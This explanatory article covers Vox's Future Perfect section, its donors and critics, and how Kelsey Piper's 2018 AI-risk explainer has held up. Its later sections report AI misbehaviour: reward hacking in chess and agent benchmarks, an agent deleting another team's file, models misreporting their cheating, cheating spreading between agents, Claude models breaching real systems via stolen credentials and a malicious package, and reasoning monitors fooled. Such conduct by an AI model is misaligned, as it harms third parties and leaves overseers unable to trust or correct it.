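# Vox's Future Perfect and Kelsey Piper's 2018 Explainer on AI Risk

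## How Vox started Future Perfect and who paid for it

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that uses ideas from effective altruism (EA) to choose what it covers. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. The section opened on 15 October 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. On 21 December that year, its staff writer Kelsey Piper published "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", which became a common introduction to the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

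Vox launched in 2014 and publishes explanatory journalism, which gives readers the background to a subject instead of only reporting the latest event. Effective altruists concentrate on a few causes, mainly global health and poverty, farm animal welfare, and existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Examples include engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The existential risk from advanced AI is usually called "AI risk".

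### The founders and their motives

Dylan Matthews, who led the new section, had worked with Vox co-founder Ezra Klein before Vox existed. Both wrote for Wonkblog, the Washington Post's policy blog, in 2013 and early 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Dylan Matthews*. In *Future Perfect*, an October 2019 talk to effective altruists, Piper traced the section to an argument the two men used to have at Wonkblog. Matthews would ask whether the Senate procedure they were covering was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was, they would "never write about anything but malaria". The joke points to a real difficulty, because daily news covers what has changed since yesterday and malaria kills people in much the same way every year.

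Matthews joined Vox in February 2014 as one of its first three employees, according to his Vox author page, *Dylan Matthews*. He wrote there about giving a kidney to a stranger, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to eradicate malaria, and effective altruism. On the day Future Perfect launched, he told Nieman Lab, for *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), that traditional newspaper sections gave too little coverage to some topics with large effects on people. He gave the example of animal welfare, which he thought editors treated as a subject for animal rights people, and did not mention AI.

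In 2015 Matthews attended EA Global, the movement's conference, and wrote in Vox that he left worried, largely because of how attendees talked about AI. Some had told him that reducing AI risk mattered enormously even if the chance of success was minute. Matthews recognised this as Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in decision theory in which a large enough promised payoff seems to justify handing over your money, however unlikely you are to receive it. He objected that acting on such reasoning would require knowing whether the chance of success was nearer 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and nobody can be that precise. He also thought AI safety work might defeat itself, since the obvious way to do it was to do more AI research. Finally, he found the whole thing self-serving, writing that computer science majors had convinced one another that the world's best hope lay in their own field of research.

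In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, the effective altruist Ryan Carey (2015) answered these objections one by one. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and whether AI might remain a mere tool. Carey's main argument was that being unsure about such questions isn't grounds for thinking something astronomically unlikely, and that someone unsure should put the odds closer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. That seems right even if 50% is generous, since three independent doubts at even odds still leave a one in eight chance. Carey borrowed a comparison from Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference. A volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and nobody dismisses campaigning for that reason.

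Carey answered the charge of self-defeat by saying that people worried about AI also lobbied politicians, forecast the technology and tried to move safety research ahead of raw capability. On self-interest, he complained that the field could not win, because critics would call it uninformed if it had no computer scientists. This is the weakest of the replies, because showing that critics are unfair does not show that the group had judged its own importance well.

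Matthews retracted his 2015 criticism of people worried about AI in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), a post of 15 April 2026, more than seven years after Future Perfect launched. He blamed his error on trusting institutional consensus and precedent over reasoning about a technology that did not yet exist. After "whiffing it in 2015", he wrote, he had learned to take this group's wild-sounding predictions much more seriously, though he remained extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth. In 2018, then, the section's lead writer was still best known in the AI debate for attacking the people worried about AI, which counts against the idea that he set up Future Perfect to promote concern about AI risk.

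Before joining Future Perfect, Piper ran Stanford's effective altruism group as a student, then managed the writing team at Triplebyte, a technical recruiting company. She also kept a blog called *The Unit of Caring*. She said in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that she had taken the job for effective altruist reasons, as one of the best ways she could find to improve the world.

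### Mission, name and staff

Matthews (2018), in *Future perfect, explained*, set out the section's mission on launch day. It started from a question that Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025) repeated seven years later: what would its writers cover if their only instruction was to write about the most important things in the world, particularly "the most important stuff that isn't already widely covered"? That last condition favored topics like factory farming and AI risk, which had few reporters, over climate change and American elections, which are also important but already had plenty.

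In her talk, Piper compared Future Perfect to sports journalism. Its writers assume that their audience cares about the most important questions in the world, just as sports journalists assume that theirs cares about sports. She distinguished this approach from that of an EA trade publication, or of a project that picks each story for the good that publishing it would do.

The name was part of the same effort, as Piper said neither Vox nor the movement wanted "Effective Altruism Vox". Effective altruists feared that readers who knew nothing else about them would take every article as the movement's official view. Vox wanted its journalists to choose and judge stories without direction from funders or from a movement they belonged to. Future Perfect passed on recommendations from the charity evaluator GiveWell, but Piper said it would cover GiveWell in detail if the organization turned out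 to be fraudulently buying yachts. She also conceded that many readers associated the section with effective altruism anyway, so the name had solved only part of the problem. Critics have separately questioned whether the staff's own convictions slanted the coverage.

Nieman Lab listed six people working on Future Perfect when it launched. Matthews led the section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. Abby Higgins and Piper wrote for it, Byrd Pinkerton produced the weekly podcast, and Sammy Fries, the engagement manager, coordinated the twice-weekly newsletter. The launch-day articles included an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty and a piece on epidemics by the official who had run President Obama's response to Ebola. By early 2019 Matthews and Piper were the only writers, and Sigal Samuel was about to join from *The Atlantic*.

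After a year, the section was publishing three or four articles a week. Piper told her audience that this was slightly slower than the rest of Vox because each writer had more to cover. The podcast's second season was about philanthropy, particularly how donors shape the values of the movements they fund.

### The Rockefeller grant

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months. Its spokesperson Matt Herrick told Nieman Lab that lifting as many people as possible out of poverty would take bold ideas. He said newly wealthy people and organisations were stepping forward to make "those big bets", and that Vox's project would explore the social impact of their efforts. Herrick was describing journalism about philanthropy and poverty, and he did not mention AI or human extinction.

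The focus on effective altruism came from the journalists. Piper told Wiblin that the foundation wanted to make room for coverage that was not tied to the news cycle and gave "not very much" editorial direction, while Klein and Matthews wanted the section to draw heavily on effective altruism. She later said that Vox already had the grant when Klein and Matthews seized on it. Piper joined after these events, so her account is second-hand, but it fits what Herrick said.

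Vox used the money to hire a few writers, a social media manager and an editor, and to move Matthews off the politics beat so that he could write for Future Perfect full time. Divided among the six people named at launch, the grant comes to about $54,000 per person per year before benefits or production costs, so Vox probably paid part of the cost from other funds.

The grant's biggest effect was to reduce the pressure to attract readers. Many departments at Vox had targets for page views, Piper said, but Future Perfect's survival did not depend on meeting one. Vox still sold advertising on the section's articles, and the income went to the main business as a bonus without affecting the section's budget. Her editors wanted people to read the articles, but a story with a small audience did not put anyone's job at risk.

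The moderator of her talk asked what would have happened without the grants. Piper thought Vox would have kept the writers, but that they would have dropped some of the stories that drew few readers and written more about plant-based meat and AI, which did well. Articles on global health and development seldom reached far beyond about 10,000 loyal readers. If she was right, the grants in that first year mostly protected coverage of subjects like malaria, since Vox would have had commercial reasons to keep covering AI.

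### Donors after 2019

Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper said in October 2019 that the foundation was not especially unhappy with the work, but that Future Perfect had been a stretch from what it normally funded. Other donors, whom she could not yet name, would fund the section for another year in much the same form. She said Vox would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker close to the movement. Direct funding from either would have made readers, and possibly the writers themselves, doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought.

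Vox published the names of its major donors in October 2021. EA Forum's *Future Perfect*, an encyclopedia entry maintained by members of the effective altruism movement, preserves the list. The list gives years but no amounts.

| Donor | Years | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 | $380,000 |
| James McClave | 2020 | none |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 | none |
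| BEMC Foundation | 2021–2023 | none |
| Building a Stronger Future (Bankman-Fried family) | 2022 | $200,000 |

The last row is not on the 2021 list, because that grant came later.

Animal Charity Evaluators applies effective altruism's method to one cause, researching and promoting the most effective ways to help animals. Its support is the easiest to trace to particular work, because Vox credited the group in the notes to a 2020 podcast season on the meat industry, presented by Samuel. The group had been a source for Piper before it became a donor. She told Wiblin that she had interviewed its staff for an article on which kinds of animal advocacy are effective. Vox's caution about taking money from the effective altruism movement evidently did not extend to organisations like this one.

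McClave also invested in the first two funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic, according to the EA Forum. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million.

Vox advertised three one-year Future Perfect fellowships in July 2021, and the section's staff grew from four people in November 2021 to nine by August 2022.

### The Bankman-Fried grant

That August, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bahamian police arrested him the next month on American fraud charges.

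Matthews (2022) disclosed the grant to readers in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, a Vox article dated 12 December. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quoted the disclosure at length. Under the grant, Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence, terms that Matthews called standard for all of the section's grants. The project was on hold, and he and his colleagues were still discussing "the best way to do good with" the money. He thought returning it was complicated, since it might never reach the people FTX had cheated.

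Defector's reporter asked Matthews and three members of Vox's communications team how much the section had already spent, and at first got no reply. On 19 December a spokesperson said it had spent $14,000, all before news of the bankruptcy and suspected fraud. Future Perfect intended to hand over the remaining $186,000 "if and when" someone created a restitution fund. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* described this as a plan to give most of the money back, which is accurate, though the plan depended on such a fund being created.

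Other newsrooms had received more from the same foundation, with $5 million going to ProPublica, a non-profit investigative outlet, and $500,000 to The Intercept. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported on 20 December that ProPublica had chosen to end the relationship and return the funds.

### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Vox still takes philanthropic money. Its ethics guidelines, as of July 2026, mention "funding from philanthropic grantmaking organizations and individuals" but don't name the donors or say how much of the money goes to Future Perfect (Vox, 2026). Readers also contribute. In the notes to *Good Robot*, a four-part series about AI from March 2025, Vox's *Future Perfect* podcast asked listeners to support the section by becoming paying Vox members.

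Vox's guidelines list advertising, membership and philanthropic grants as its sources of income and state that none of them influences its journalists' work. Vox also promises to tell readers when it writes about a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship. Read literally, this promise covers a company that funds Vox, but not clearly an AI company in which a Vox donor holds shares, a situation that McClave's investment in Anthropic could create. For such cases, the guidelines promise only to disclose conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate".

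## What Piper's explainer argued and how its claims have held up

On 2 November 2018, seven weeks before the explainer, Piper published *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* in Vox. According to its subtitle, the risk "isn't just a weird worry of Elon Musk". She had a similar objection in mind when she wrote the longer explainer. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, she said she often heard that AI risk sounded like people in Silicon Valley deciding that Silicon Valley would save or destroy the world. She answered that people in computing had raised the worry since the field's early days and that many researchers studying it worked in universities. She added that, in polls, people in Silicon Valley were less worried than the general public.

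Vox gave Piper several weeks to write the piece and several more to revise it, though she normally tried to file a story there before going home. Her editor first listed about ten questions that a smart person might ask after hearing only that effective altruists cared about AI, such as why nobody could just turn the AI off. The published article answers nine questions in more than 5,000 words. Piper could have had 8,000, but thought the extra length would not add understanding.

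She also tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible". Wiblin had asked whether alarm about a powerful technology might push companies and countries to race for it. Piper said this concern was partly why she wrote about accidents that would benefit nobody, including the system's creators, and left out talk of ending death or colonising the galaxy.

### The argument

Taken out of its question-and-answer form, Piper's explainer rests on six premises:

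1. General AI, meaning systems that can surpass human abilities in many domains, is possible and may not be far off.
2. AI systems pursue the goals they learned in training, which can differ from the goals their designers intended.
3. Capable systems will tend to gather resources and resist interference, because this helps with almost any goal.
4. People may be unable to shut such a system down, or may not realise in time that they should.
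5. Many companies and governments will build advanced AI, so everyone's safety depends on the least cautious of them.
6. Very few people are working on the problem.

Her conclusion was fairly modest. Whether or not humanity should be afraid, she wrote, "we should definitely be doing our homework".

Piper's case for general AI was mostly about computing power. Researchers had lacked it for most of the field's history, and many algorithms that had seemed useless worked well on faster machines. The cost of computing was still falling about tenfold every ten years. She also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out this idea in 1965. The process could begin with a system that was worse than people at everything except engineering AI.

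Recursive self-improvement makes the danger more sudden, but the argument does not depend on it. Piper told Wiblin she thought a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to superhuman ability, was quite likely. She still wanted a case for safety research that would persuade readers who found that idea complicated or doubtful.

The gap between learned and intended goals is easiest to see in specification gaming, where an AI system does what its stated goal or score rewards but not what its designers wanted. Piper took her examples from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated organisms to learn to jump and scored them by how far their feet rose above the ground. The organisms scored very well without jumping, by growing into tall poles and doing flips.

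Piper based the third premise on *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An AI with the goal of winning at chess captures pieces because that makes winning more likely. For the same reason, it would improve the algorithm it uses to evaluate positions if it could, and take over more computing power to consider more moves. It would also stop someone from turning off its computer during a game if it detected the attempt and had a way to prevent it. It wouldn't need to be programmed to want to survive, because it can't win if its computer is off. Goals like these, which help with almost any final goal, are called instrumental goals.

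Shutting the system down then becomes difficult for two reasons. A system that could predict that people would turn it off if they got nervous would choose answers that kept them calm, or even pretend to be less capable than it was. And if it had internet access, it could email copies of itself elsewhere or hack other computers, so switching off one machine would achieve little. Piper thought giving AI systems internet access was probably a terrible idea, but expected developers to do it anyway because the systems needed it to learn and to make money.

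### From parole algorithms to extinction

Many readers in 2018 already knew about algorithms that predict which convicted criminals will reoffend. These algorithms learn from the records of a justice system biased against black and low-income people, so their predictions will probably be biased too. Rosie Campbell, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said in the explainer that failures like this were small versions of the larger worry about AI. In each case, what people tell a system to do differs from what they actually want.

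While writing, Piper came to see public arguments about bias and transparency as part of the same subject as AI risk, though others treated them as a distraction from it. She told Wiblin that developers were using techniques with visible failures, and that "scaling them up will mean scaling up the failure modes". She said that Matthews, who in 2015 had attacked the people worried about AI, had not seen this argument before and found it compelling. She didn't claim to have converted him single-handedly, and thought he had never been as far from her view as his public scepticism implied.

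The comparison supports only part of the argument, though. A parole algorithm is good evidence that systems can depart from their designers' intentions, but it just produces a score and does nothing to protect itself or gain resources, so it isn't evidence that systems will resist correction. The same is true of the games. Piper wrote that goal-driven systems already preserve themselves and accumulate resources, in the form of "weird glitches in games", but none of the glitches she described shows either behavior. The pole-shaped organisms exploited a loophole in a scoring rule and had no representation of the world outside the simulation.

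So the step from glitches to extinction depends on Omohundro's reasoning, which in 2018 was almost entirely theoretical. In Piper's scenario, someone asks a sophisticated AI to estimate a number with high confidence. The AI works out that it could be more confident if it had all the world's computers, and releases a biological weapon to get them. This requires a system that values nothing except confidence in its answer and never counts any level of confidence as enough. The system must also be able to plan and carry out a mass killing, and get past everyone trying to stop it. A sceptic could accept every example on Krakovna's list and still expect expensive accidents rather than human extinction.

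Piper's best defence is that she was arguing for research, and the case for research requires only that the danger be plausible. I think this defends her conclusion but not everything in the article.

Piper originally warned in the explainer's opening paragraphs that careless deployment of advanced AI "could end all life on earth". This goes further than any of the six premises, since a system that killed every human would have no evident reason to kill all other life. Vox later changed the sentence to say that AI "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The new wording is closer to the usual meaning of existential risk, which covers more than extinction, but it is vaguer and harder for a newcomer to picture.

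### Sceptics and "most experts"

Piper gave some space to sceptics. She mentioned their complaints that AI programs needed enormous amounts of structured data and that self-driving cars were still mediocre after billions of dollars of investment. She cited an op-ed in which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, denied that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. She paired it with a reply by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford.

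She then suggested that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Her example was Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still favoured precautions and guidelines. The two sides did agree that some research was worth doing, but they still disagreed about how likely disaster was. Someone who puts the odds at one in ten would spend far more on prevention than someone who puts them at one in a million.

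Piper was least careful in the article when she wrote that most experts in AI thought it posed a much larger risk of total human extinction than climate change did. Her reason was that analysts of existential risk thought climate change was unlikely to cause extinction. But those analysts are a different group from AI experts, so their opinion can't show what most AI experts believe. Elsewhere in it, she wrote that the field was far from a consensus.

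Katja Grace and colleagues questioned machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the best-known survey of the time. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. Anyone who holds that view and thinks climate change will almost certainly not kill everyone would agree with Piper's comparison. But Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents to make that comparison, so Piper presented a reasonable inference as a report of expert opinion.

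### Reading a book, and fifty researchers

Piper listed reading a book and retaining an understanding of its concepts among the things AI could not do in 2018. Current models can take in a whole book, explain its argument and answer questions about it. People can still argue about whether this counts as understanding, and a model may not keep what it has read from one conversation to the next, but the claim no longer holds as a statement about what engineers know how to build. This supports her larger argument, because she had warned readers not to conclude from such limits that general AI must be a long way off.

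In 2018, Piper reported an estimate that about 50 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. By 2025 there were roughly 600, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 or so in governance and other non-technical work. These figures are estimates in full-time equivalents and probably miss some organisations. Whether there is still a shortage of researchers also depends on how hard the problem is and how fast AI is advancing.

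### Specification gaming since 2018

Specification gaming has moved from toy simulations to the most advanced commercial systems, where researchers often call it reward hacking or cheating. One experiment closely resembled Omohundro's example. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models play against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat, and told them to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board, and never won by normal play. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs.

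These models reached their goal in a way nobody intended, as Piper had said more powerful systems would. They did not resist being switched off, so the experiment does not directly support that part of Omohundro's argument.

The behaviour also appears in more ordinary work. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test run described there, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still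 using.

The scores confirm that the problem Piper described still exists and affects useful products, but not that it gets worse as systems become more capable. Some of the strongest models had the lowest rates, although the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in cybersecurity exercises. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concluded that training methods mattered as well as ability. This is more encouraging than the explainer's picture of increasingly adversarial machines, but AISI added that a constant rate of cheating could do more damage as models find methods that are more harmful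 or harder to detect.

AISI's results also bear on Piper's worry that systems would give misleading answers about themselves. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when testers asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. This may not be deception, because some models may have misunderstood the rules. But an honest mistake can be as unhelpful as a lie to someone deciding whether to stop a system.

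Piper wrote about AI systems largely one at a time and did not discuss a problem that newer research has found, which is that cheating can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. A third of them cheated in the first round, with no example to copy, after being told that any work that passed the visible tests would count. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled as rejected still copied it, so catching one offender may not be enough to stop the spread.

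### Breaking into other systems

Piper's warning that an AI with internet access could "hack vulnerable systems elsewhere" has literally come true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to find hidden text on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

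In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number. To buy the number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

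This is much better evidence for instrumental goals than anything available in 2018. The exercise had nothing to do with money, but the model sought money because it would help. However, the resources it sought were small and tied to the task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to escape oversight. The model also did not copy itself elsewhere, the other behavior Piper had warned about. The testers had made an attack more likely by telling the model to hack and turning off the safeguards that protect the public versions.

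The models also did not pursue their task regardless of the consequences. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Weaker hints made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not much change what it did.

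The incidents support Piper's point about shutdown, though not quite in the way she foresaw. No model blocked a shutdown, because nobody knew there was a reason to attempt one. Anthropic found one January 2026 break-in only in August, after its first search of the records had missed it. When the company later tested monitors that read models' reasoning, they failed to flag the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

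They also complicate the premise about the least cautious developer. Piper had expected cautious developers to keep their systems off the internet and reckless ones to cause the trouble. Anthropic employs safety researchers and was running these tests to find dangerous abilities before release, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner still put real companies at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions.

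## Criticism of the section and the replies

An early and detailed criticism of Future Perfect came from inside effective altruism. In January 2019, three months after the launch, *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism* (kbog, 2019) advised users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to share Piper's articles but to check her colleagues' work before sharing it.

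### Flawed articles

kbog went through six articles and objected to the reasoning in two of them. Matthews had written that a nuclear war could make "much or all of humankind" vanish, which kbog said no model with realistic numbers of warheads supported. In a piece on whether it would be right to kill Hitler as a baby, Matthews had dwelt on how little anyone can know about the history that would have followed. kbog thought this neglected expected value, which means weighing each possible outcome by how likely it is. The chance that things might have gone worse is no reason to stop comparing.

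kbog objected to the other four articles mostly because their subjects seemed to have little to do with finding the best ways to do good. The articles covered Kamala Harris's record on criminal justice, Microsoft's $500 million housing plan for Seattle, Cory Booker's proposal for government savings accounts for children, and a book about marijuana. kbog also complained that the Harris article, by German Lopez, treated "progressive" as a substitute for making the world better and did not examine what Harris's decisions had achieved.

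Several commenters disagreed. casebash pointed out that poor journalism and a lack of EA perspective are different faults, and that Future Perfect was only inspired by the movement. A former co-president of Yale's EA group defended the Booker article, arguing that the US will spend far more on domestic social programmes than on foreign aid, so helping it spend well could do a lot of good. Aidan O'Gara noted that Matthews had in fact endorsed acting under uncertainty, using the example that foiling a nuclear terrorist plot is worthwhile even if nobody can foresee the long-term effects. kbog discovered that Vox had only updated and republished the Hitler article, which dated from 2015, and kbog changed "poor" to "flawed" in the post.

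The argument about nuclear war was the most substantial. A leading study of nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, had found a peak drop of 7.5°C. It assumed that countries would use every weapon in the world, including 10,000 American and 10,000 Russian ones, and kbog pointed out that the real stockpiles were much smaller. kbog's own estimate for an unlimited exchange was 2–3°C. A commenter called Denkenberger had built a probabilistic model with a similar median but about a 20% chance that agriculture would collapse. Matthews therefore had little support for "all", but that chance is high enough to take "much" seriously.

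kbog picked the six articles and did not count how many others were sound, so the post can't show how often the section went wrong. Aaron Gertler's defence was just as loose. He wrote that Future Perfect had produced more good journalism about EA causes in a few months than perhaps all the journalism before it.

Another commenter wondered whether Rockefeller was paying Vox by the article, which would reward it for publishing many weak ones. Piper did not join the thread, but she answered the question the next month in her interview with Wiblin and Harris. She said that the foundation did not pay per article, and that the section covered politics and other subjects outside EA's priorities to apply EA's questions and approaches to them. This is a good answer to the complaint about irrelevant subjects, but it does little to defend the Harris article, since applying EA's approach to Harris's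 record would have meant asking what her decisions did for people.

During the discussion, kbog accused Vox of knowingly publishing biased work for money and political advantage, then withdrew the charge and blamed implicit bias among the staff instead.

### Short articles from a liberal outlet

Even an accurate article may be too short to teach a complicated idea. The Centre for Effective Altruism had made this argument in its "fidelity model" of spreading ideas. It said that simplifying an idea to promote it can remove so much that the audience can't act on what is left, so the movement should prefer formats like long podcasts. When Wiblin raised this, Piper largely agreed. She said that one 2,000-word article would rarely change a reader's understanding of a complicated idea, and that Vox couldn't claim to have done good just because many people had read one. She hoped that some readers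 would follow the links, and that many articles would add up over time.

Wiblin asked whether the section could publish half as many articles at twice the length. Piper replied that longer articles were fine but that Vox considered frequent publication essential to keeping readers engaged.

Her better answer was that coverage of AI risk could be useful without teaching anyone much. She imagined a talented person who decides to work on AI safety and tells their friends. The friends might say they had heard it was important, or they might think of a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". Piper thought friends' reactions mattered to many people choosing a career, though she admitted the effect was hard to quantify. She was unsure whether teaching the public finer points, such as the difference between slow and fast takeoff, would achieve much more.

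A single article can plausibly do this, but readers may then approve of AI safety research without being able to judge the case for it. This is close to the risk described in the fidelity model.

Another worry was that readers might come to see effective altruism and its causes as liberal, because Vox had a centre-left reputation and Future Perfect was probably the only section of its kind at a news organisation. O'Gara imagined a future in which Vox was the most popular "EA" platform and the average effective altruist was "liberal first, effective altruist second". He suggested the movement adopt political neutrality as an official virtue. kbog preferred to judge political questions on the evidence, like any others, while taking extra care not to alienate people.

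Piper also opposed asking effective altruists to keep out of politics. She wanted more people making the case to conservative audiences, and thought newspapers of every kind should cover existential risk. She said that almost everyone wants to prevent the destruction of civilisation, and that she had met conservatives who supported Trump because they thought Hillary Clinton was more likely to cause a nuclear war. She was less sure about factory farming, and doubted that *The Wall Street Journal* would cover it even with a grant.

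But Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she wasn't sure a newspaper's AI department would do anything good unless it hired people with a background in the EA community. About 70% of the movement leaned left in a 2024 survey, as Forlini (2026) noted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, so a conservative outlet would have few suitable candidates.

Effective altruism did become a partisan target in 2026. That September, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and the Pentagon official Emil Michael called its ideology dangerous. None of these remarks mentions Vox or Future Perfect. Forlini traced the hostility to the administration's opposition to AI regulation, which it feared would help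 China and hurt the stock market. The administration would have had those reasons regardless of what Vox published, so the attacks are poor evidence that a liberal outlet turned AI risk into a partisan issue.

Left-wing writers also attacked the movement that autumn. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it as a justification for hoarding wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) examined the grants made by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2025, nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants went to long-term and existential risks, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. Jacobin complained that AI safety money mostly circulates within a small, privileged community. Both articles criticize the movement and its donors rather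 than Vox's journalism, but they make it hard to describe concern about AI risk as simply a liberal cause.

The philosopher Peter Singer answered the Pentagon in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He pointed to the $1.4 billion that donors had given through GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a strong defence of the movement's work on global health, but the administration's quarrel was mainly about AI.

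### Publicity that could backfire

Some effective altruists feared that publicity for their causes could do harm. In her October 2019 talk, Piper said the concern was simplest for biosecurity, where an article might draw attention to a powerful way of hurting people.

For AI, Piper described two stories that readers might take away. In the simple one, technology companies will probably do something stupid, and governments should regulate them before they do. In the other, anyone developing advanced AI, including a government or a non-profit, will face very hard technical problems that would probably lead to bad results even under regulations that looked very conservative. If journalists persuaded many people of the simple story and the other turned out to be true, they might have used up public approval and obstructed useful work. Piper was unsure how her own articles affected this, and asked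 effective altruists to email her when an article seemed likely to cause problems.

Piper's explainer contained material for both the technical story and the one about reckless companies, and a reader could easily remember only the second. Anthropic's accidental break-ins of 2026 fit the technical story better because they happened during safety testing.

Still, people who believe the simple story can also act on the other one. For example, a government could require developers to solve particular technical problems before releasing a model. The danger is weak rules that make people feel safe, and there is little evidence that Vox's coverage encouraged such rules.

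Cruder stories would also have appeared in the press if Future Perfect had stayed silent. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticises the alarming headlines that followed ChatGPT's release, including one about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots". It also reports that a Guardian journalist said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Publishers therefore had a commercial reason to run frightening stories. Gertler said in 2019 that he would much rather a journalist new to AI risk started with Piper than with other popular coverage.

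### Reporters who belonged to the movement

Piper told her 2019 audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. A team like that could favour the movement without instruction from a donor, because its members already shared many of the movement's views about which problems matter and which experts to trust.

Piper's working habits give this objection some support. She looked for story ideas in EA forums, chat channels and Facebook groups, where questions that confused people often made good articles. In her talk, the first evidence she gave that Future Perfect was doing any good was that GiveWell's donors had credited Vox with about $250,000 of donations in 2018. This is a reasonable measure, but it also gave the section's staff a reason to want readers to keep trusting GiveWell, which Piper had promised to expose if it misused money.

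Members of the movement saw this closeness as an advantage. In the comments on kbog's post, Gertler praised Vox for hiring Piper, who had no journalism experience as far as he knew, but who understood the subject well and was committed to EA goals. O'Gara wanted to "make Future Perfect more EA, not less".

Piper's defence was that even the best reporter in the world would struggle to cover an unfamiliar beat accurately. That justifies hiring people who understand AI safety, but they don't have to belong to the movement that funds much of the field.

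Piper has also disclosed donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. This is a milder conflict of interest than owning shares in an AI company, because a donor makes no money when MIRI does well. But the donations show that she found the case for AI safety convincing enough to spend her own money on it, which readers of her articles on the subject would want to know.

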